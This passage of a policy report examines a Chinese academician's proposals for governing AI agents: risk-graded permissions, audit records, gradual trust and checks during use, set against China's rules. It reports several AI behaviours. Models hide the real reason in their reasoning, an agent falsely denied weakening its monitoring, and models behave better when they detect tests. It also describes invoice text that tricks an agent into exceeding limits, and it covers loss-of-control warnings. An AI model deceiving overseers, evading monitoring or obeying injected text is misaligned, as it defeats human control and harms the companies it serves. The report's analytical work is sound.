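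Even at a steady share, the number of exploited flaws comes to about 1,400 in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 when the same share is applied to the 2025 total. But the figures do not show how many of those attacks involved agents, and defenders also use AI to find flaws. The doubling is also far smaller than the hundredfold increase in the speed of discovery that Zhou Hongyi attributed to Anthropic's Mythos model at the June conference.

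The repair figures give firmer support to Wu's worry about slow defenders. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been repaired without anyone updating the ledger, but a gap that large gives attackers time to exploit flaws that remain open.

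### General intelligence, loss of control and catastrophe

At the 2023 conference, Wu used "general AI" (通用AI) to mean a single model that could support many kinds of business by applying what it had learned in one to another. He expected it to activate only the parts it needed, which would save power and money. He did not suggest that such a model would surpass people or escape their control.

Wu ends his interview by saying that humans should always retain control over their collaboration with AI. He had just said that users can have an agent propose a plan but make the final decision themselves, so he was talking about everyday supervision. At the June conference, he called a new approach to defence a matter of life and death for digital security. The phrase "loss of control over decisions" (决策失控) in Economic Daily's article comes from another speaker, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer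 of China's industry ministry.

Wu gives no view on superintelligence or human extinction in these reports, but that does not mean he dismisses either. The interview was about the risks of agents, and the June meeting was about cybersecurity. These subjects can be discussed openly in China. At the World AI Conference in July, the safety organization Concordia AI (安远AI) released a new version of a platform that tracks loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and harmful manipulation. The platform covers more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Economic Information Daily.

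In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, defines superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses humans in every respect. He warns that it would be so powerful that even a small mismatch with human values could be catastrophic. He thinks the usual method of teaching models human values, training them on people's ratings of their answers, would probably fail with such a system. He would rather slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety. Wu's remedies depend on a person being able to understand an agent's plan and refuse it, while Zeng worries about systems for which this is no longer possible.

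Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Venice statement from these meetings warned that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for humanity, according to the Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (AI国际安全论坛, 2024).

The group's London statement of April 2026 is closer to Wu's concerns. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very limited resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*. The signatories worried most about who would obtain these abilities, whereas Wu focused on how the attacks would unfold. They also saw the problems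 in cybersecurity as a warning of later dangers, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

Zhang went further in an interview with China Economic Times, which had also interviewed Wu. He said advanced models might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons or deadly viruses. He also called it a major risk that each generation of models does more of the work of building the next, while people do less. Yet he had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training, because he thought competitors would speed up if one company stopped. He did sign a shorter statement that ranked the risk from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

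The most official of these warnings came in November 2026 from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Wu's interview and June speech predate the essay.

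## What safeguards and rules does he propose, and how do they compare with China's regulation?

Wu made most of his proposals in his China Economic Times interview, which China Daily excerpted in March 2026. He wants regulations and technical measures to work together. Most of the specific measures limit what an agent may do or record what it has done.

### One invoice, from request to payment

The scheme starts with permissions that depend on risk. An agent could have full permission for simple information queries but would face strict thresholds for finance, privacy and other risky areas. For example, if a small manufacturer asked an agent to find and pay an invoice, the payment would face a strict threshold.

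The agent can search the purchase records freely. Emails contain private information, so the finance manager lets it open only the folder where invoices arrive. It finds two invoices there for 48,000 yuan, one of them a fraudster's copy with a different bank account. The agent picks the copy, but it has no permission to pay that much by itself.

Wu says users can require an agent to propose a plan and leave the final decision to them. Under this safeguard, the agent proposes to pay 48,000 yuan into an account the company has never used. The manager notices the unfamiliar account, phones the supplier and refuses. If the plan had said only "pay the seal supplier 48,000 yuan", she would probably have approved it, so the safeguard depends heavily on what the plan includes.

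Wu also wants a record of everything an agent does, including how it reached its decisions, which tools it used and what it changed in its memory. If the manager had approved the payment, the record would show which invoice the agent opened, whether it compared the account with earlier payments and what she saw before she agreed. It would also show whether the agent had saved the fraudster's account as the supplier's, in which case next month's payment would go there too.

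The agent's authority would grow gradually, beginning with simple, low-risk tasks. In the first month it might only draft payments. After that it might pay regular suppliers up to 2,000 yuan into accounts they have used before, while payments to new accounts would still go to the manager.

The supplier may also have an agent. The two agents need to agree on whether "settled" means that the bank has accepted the payment or that the money has arrived, or one will keep requesting payment for a bill that the other has marked as paid. Wu wants common communication protocols and interface standards to reduce such conflicts. He also wants regulations that define the limits of permission and improve how users consent to the use of their data.

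Wu does not specify in the excerpts where a limit should be enforced. If the 2,000-yuan limit is only written in the agent's instructions, text hidden in a fake invoice may cause the agent to ignore it. The limit will hold regardless of what the agent has read if the bank credential it uses cannot send more than 2,000 yuan.

### Checks before, during and after use

Wu added to the scheme in November 2026. Science and Technology Daily published his comments on the last day of the Wuzhen summit, in Cui Shuang's (崔爽, 2026) *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？*. Wu said that a traditional app has fairly fixed functions, while an agent learns, changes and may call other agents. A test before launch can therefore cover only part of what the agent will later do.

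He proposed checks before use, audits of behaviour during use, and tracing and evidence collection afterwards. A check before use might confirm that the invoice agent's credential is limited to 2,000 yuan. An audit during use might show that the agent has started opening personnel files. The March scheme already included the record, but under this proposal someone would examine it while the agent was still working.

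In July, Economic Information Daily had reported a similar view among industry experts, who no longer considered a single test before launch enough for agents and wanted safety work to continue for as long as the agents were in use.

Wu also called for security testing and a platform for "situational awareness" of agent security, which would pool signals from many systems. Where one company would see only a single payment to an unfamiliar account, a platform covering 300 companies might show that forty agents had proposed payments to the same account on one morning. The platform would also hold data on what those companies buy and from whom, making it a target for attackers. Cui's article does not say who would run the platform.

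### Tired approvers, incomplete logs and misplaced trust

People stop reading requests when they get too many. This is well studied in doctors, whose prescribing software warns them about allergies and drug interactions. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

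If a company's agents ask for 200 approvals a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the manager has ten hours of checking to do. Graded permissions can cut this to half an hour if only ten requests a day cross the threshold. A Siemens cybersecurity executive whom Cui interviewed also wants the amount of human supervision to depend on the risk of the task.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. Their five levels correspond to the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could keep a very capable agent at the approver level for payments and let it work unsupervised on stock reports. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, since one that must ask about everything saves little work. In *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents* (2026),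 Ou questions whether "restrict first, unlock later" is the right default for AI products.

Logs can reliably record that an agent sent a payment, but the explanation of why it did so usually comes from the model itself, which may omit the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, but the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring in 2026 shows that the problem persists.

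Inspecting the inside of the model is not yet a dependable alternative. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026) that models have so many parameters that it is hard to trace an output to its cause. Companies can get around part of this problem by having the mail server, the payment system and the bank each keep a record that the agent cannot edit. Investigators could then establish what the agent did, even if they remained unsure why it did it. Tencent already does a version of this. Its vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Cui that the company puts agents into its ordinary system of accounts and permissions and records their data access, tool calls and actions.

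Gradual trust depends on the assumption that good behaviour on easy tasks predicts good behaviour on hard ones. Suppose the agent pays 200 small invoices without a mistake. By a standard statistical calculation, its error rate on such invoices is probably below 1.5%. But this record is very weak evidence of how the agent would handle a 48,000-yuan invoice from a new supplier, and no evidence of how it would handle one that a fraudster wrote to deceive it.

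Models may also behave more safely when they detect signs of a test. The academy's report cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory acted more safely under evaluation than in realistic settings. A trial period without problems is therefore limited evidence that a model will be safe in real use.

Wu's proposal can still work if companies trust an agent with particular kinds of task instead of rewarding it with general trust. They can also disguise some tests as routine work, as the academy recommends, and restart the trial when the model changes. A trial of one agent does not protect a company from faults that all its agents share. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many agents in one organization may run on the same model and could therefore share vulnerabilities. It advises authorizing and monitoring each agent separately.

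### Fang Binxing's "four nos"

While Wu focuses mostly on what people should allow an agent to do, the academician Fang Binxing focuses on what an AI system must never be able to allow itself to do. Under his "four nos", as Guangming Online reported them in November 2026, AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own evolution, use resources but not expand them in a self-sustaining loop, and call tools but not widen its own permissions. China Youth Daily had reported the same four rules in October from a speaker it did not name.

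Both schemes restrict an agent's permissions, and neither would let the invoice agent raise its own payment limit. Fang's rules on self-improvement and resources go further than anything in Wu's interview. For example, an agent might stay within every payment limit but still break Fang's third rule if it used the money it saved to rent more servers, then used those servers to find more savings.

Wu's version is easier to put into practice because a company can write down a payment limit and test it. Fang's second rule needs a definition of "evolution". If the term covers notes in an agent's memory, a manager must approve hundreds of them a day and will tire of it. If it covers only changes to the underlying model, an agent could still alter its behaviour considerably through its notes. Wu's requirement to log memory updates would at least let someone see that happening.

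### Active immunity

Wu's agent scheme restrains the agents that a company uses. To defend against agents that attack the company, he argued for "active immunity" at the Internet Security Conference in June 2026. Shen Changxiang, another engineering academician, has long used the phrase in Chinese cybersecurity for trusted computing, in which hardware checks that nobody has tampered with a computer's software.

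According to Economic Daily, Wu wants a broader, continuous operation that covers prediction, defence, detection, response and recovery and brings together procedures, staff and technology. The defence would work somewhat like an agent, sensing events, anticipating the next move and adapting. If a hostile agent began testing passwords at one entrance, the system would tighten security at the others before the agent reached them.

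A defence that acts this fast will also make mistakes quickly. If a company's systems handle 100,000 legitimate actions a day and the defence wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, staff will have 100 blocked actions a day to sort out. That is a nuisance in an office, but in a hospital or a factory a wrong block could do as much harm as an attack. The report of Wu's speech gives no error rates or trial results.

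His business advice follows from the same idea. Most users cannot build their own defences for agents, so he told security firms to sell protection as a managed service. They would review an agent's security while the customer develops it, monitor it and respond to problems while it runs, and reassess its risks when it changes.

360, whose founder chairs the conference, had an obvious interest in this advice. It also co-wrote a June 2026 report on enterprise agents (中国信息通信研究院 and 三六零, 2026) that promotes their wider use. More agents mean more customers for protection, and a service contract brings in money every year, while a firewall is largely a single sale. The advice may still be sound, especially for small companies without security staff. But Wu's warning about hacked agents also applies to security providers, because a provider that watches every customer's agents needs deep access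 to all of them, and an attacker who broke into it could reach them all.

### What the law already requires

China has no general AI law, so the binding rules come from several sources. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. This requirement resembles the check before use that Wu proposes, but the measures exempt companies that build agents only for internal use, such as in their own accounts departments.

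Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to the user and some hidden in the file. The academy found that much AI content on short-video platforms still lacked labels, and that hidden labels easily disappear when someone compresses or edits a file. Labels help viewers judge a video, but they do little to prevent mistakes by AI agents, such as paying the wrong supplier.

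The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for agents. An older provision, which requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, is closer to Wu's audit record. These logs could record that the agent contacted the bank, but would not normally record why it chose one invoice over another.

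Of Wu's proposals, better consent has the strongest basis in existing Chinese law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already makes consent the usual condition for using personal data and generally requires separate consent for sensitive data such as financial accounts. AI agents complicate consent because a user who approves one task may not know which other tools and models will receive the data. In July 2026, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, signed a voluntary pact on personal information protection for AI agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

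### Who controls the data, and when it may leave China

Wu's proposals for agents do not cover data ownership, data's role as a factor of production or its transfer abroad, all of which are central to Chinese policy. A December 2022 policy document separated the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to trade products made from it, rather than assigning data a single owner, as Zhang Xinbao explains in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* (张新宝, 2023). For example, a machine maker might hold the sensor readings from a customer's pump while a software firm has the right to train a model on them.

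In *数据分层确权的法理构造* (时建中, 2025), Shi Jianzhong argues that vague property rules for data give companies too little incentive to supply or trade it. Under Wu's scheme, a user's consent may therefore not settle whether an agent's maker can reuse what the agent learned while carrying out its tasks.

China has binding rules on transferring data abroad. Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, describe three main routes: a government security assessment, a standard contract or certification. Since March 2024, the route has depended mainly on the kind of data and the number of people it concerns, and many small transfers need none of the three. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Innovation Path of “Point-to-Surface Interaction” in the Nested Structure*, add that special zones such as Qianhai and Hengqin can test different arrangements within the national system. An AI agent that sends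 an invoice to a model on a foreign server may be making such a transfer without its user noticing.

### The government's guidance on agents

On 8 May 2026, about two months after Wu's interview, China's internet regulator, state planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued implementation opinions on AI agents, the document closest to his scheme. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right.

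*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Caixin magazine's analysis, explains that the opinions sort decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent is doing and to make the final decision, and agents must not exceed their authorization. In the invoice case, changing a supplier's bank details might be for the user alone, a payment might need authorization, and the agent could search for the invoice by itself.

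The bilingual text published by Sinocism also promotes an Agent Interconnection Protocol and tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. It recommends that China introduce agents in easy applications before difficult ones. Wu's gradual authorization is different because it concerns how much authority a particular agent gets.

These similarities do not show that Wu influenced the document, because such ideas were circulating before his interview. In October 2025, the China Software Industry Association issued a voluntary standard on the security of agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求* (中国软件行业协会, 2025).

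Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the opinions guidelines, and the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting policy document aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms. Nair overstates their force in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* by calling them binding. Such guidance can still influence companies that depend on official goodwill. The opinions also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies once regulators issue them.

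In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes the policy as a way to "coordinate development and security" and cites a target of more than 70% adoption for agents and smart devices by 2027. The reports of Wu's proposals do not quote him using that phrase, but his advice to start agents on simple jobs is one way to apply it. The target could work against that advice, because a manager who has to show high adoption by 2027 has a reason to cut the trial period short.

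### The Wuzhen pact

On 4 November 2026, 20 organizations issued a self-regulation pact for agents at the Wuzhen summit. It carries out the opinions' call for industry self-regulation, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu helped draft it, as did the security companies 360, Qi An Xin and Sangfor, which could sell some of the protection the pact calls for.

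Its eight measures overlap with much of what Wu proposes. *《智能体发展自律公约》来了 推动行业规范创新* (中华网, 2026) lists verifiable identities for agents, shared infrastructure, risk assessment, monitoring during operation, and the user's right to know, choose and keep final control. Cui reports that the signatories also promise to develop emergency cut-offs for abnormal behaviour and to share information about risks.

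The pact is not binding, as *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (DoNews, 2026) points out, and its effect will depend on whether companies build the promises into their products. The signatories say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. The reports mention no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

The table compares Wu's proposals with the closest Chinese rule as of early December 2026.

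| Wu's proposal | Closest rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| User consent for access to data | Personal Information Protection Law | Binding, with exceptions |
| Checks before use | 2023 generative AI measures | Binding for some public services |
| Record of all agent behaviour | Six months of network logs | Binding for network logs, not for a full record of decisions |
| Permissions graded by risk | May 2026 opinions | Official guidance, not law |
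| Final decision by a person | May 2026 opinions, Wuzhen pact | Official guidance and a voluntary promise |
| Common protocols | Agent Interconnection Protocol, Wuzhen pact | Encouraged and voluntary |
| Authority that grows with trust | No direct equivalent | Neither binding nor a specific voluntary promise |
| Platform to monitor agent security | General support for risk monitoring in the opinions | Neither binding nor a specific voluntary promise |
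| Active immunity and managed services | No direct equivalent | Neither; advice to industry |

Some of these entries may change soon. Xi Jinping has told the Politburo that China must speed up its work on AI laws, policies, standards and ethical norms, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The State Council also called for faster progress on AI legislation in its legislative plan for 2026. Wang thinks narrow laws aimed at typical risks would suit such fast-changing products. Lawmakers could then require a full audit record for agents that handle money without first deciding how to regulate every other use of AI.
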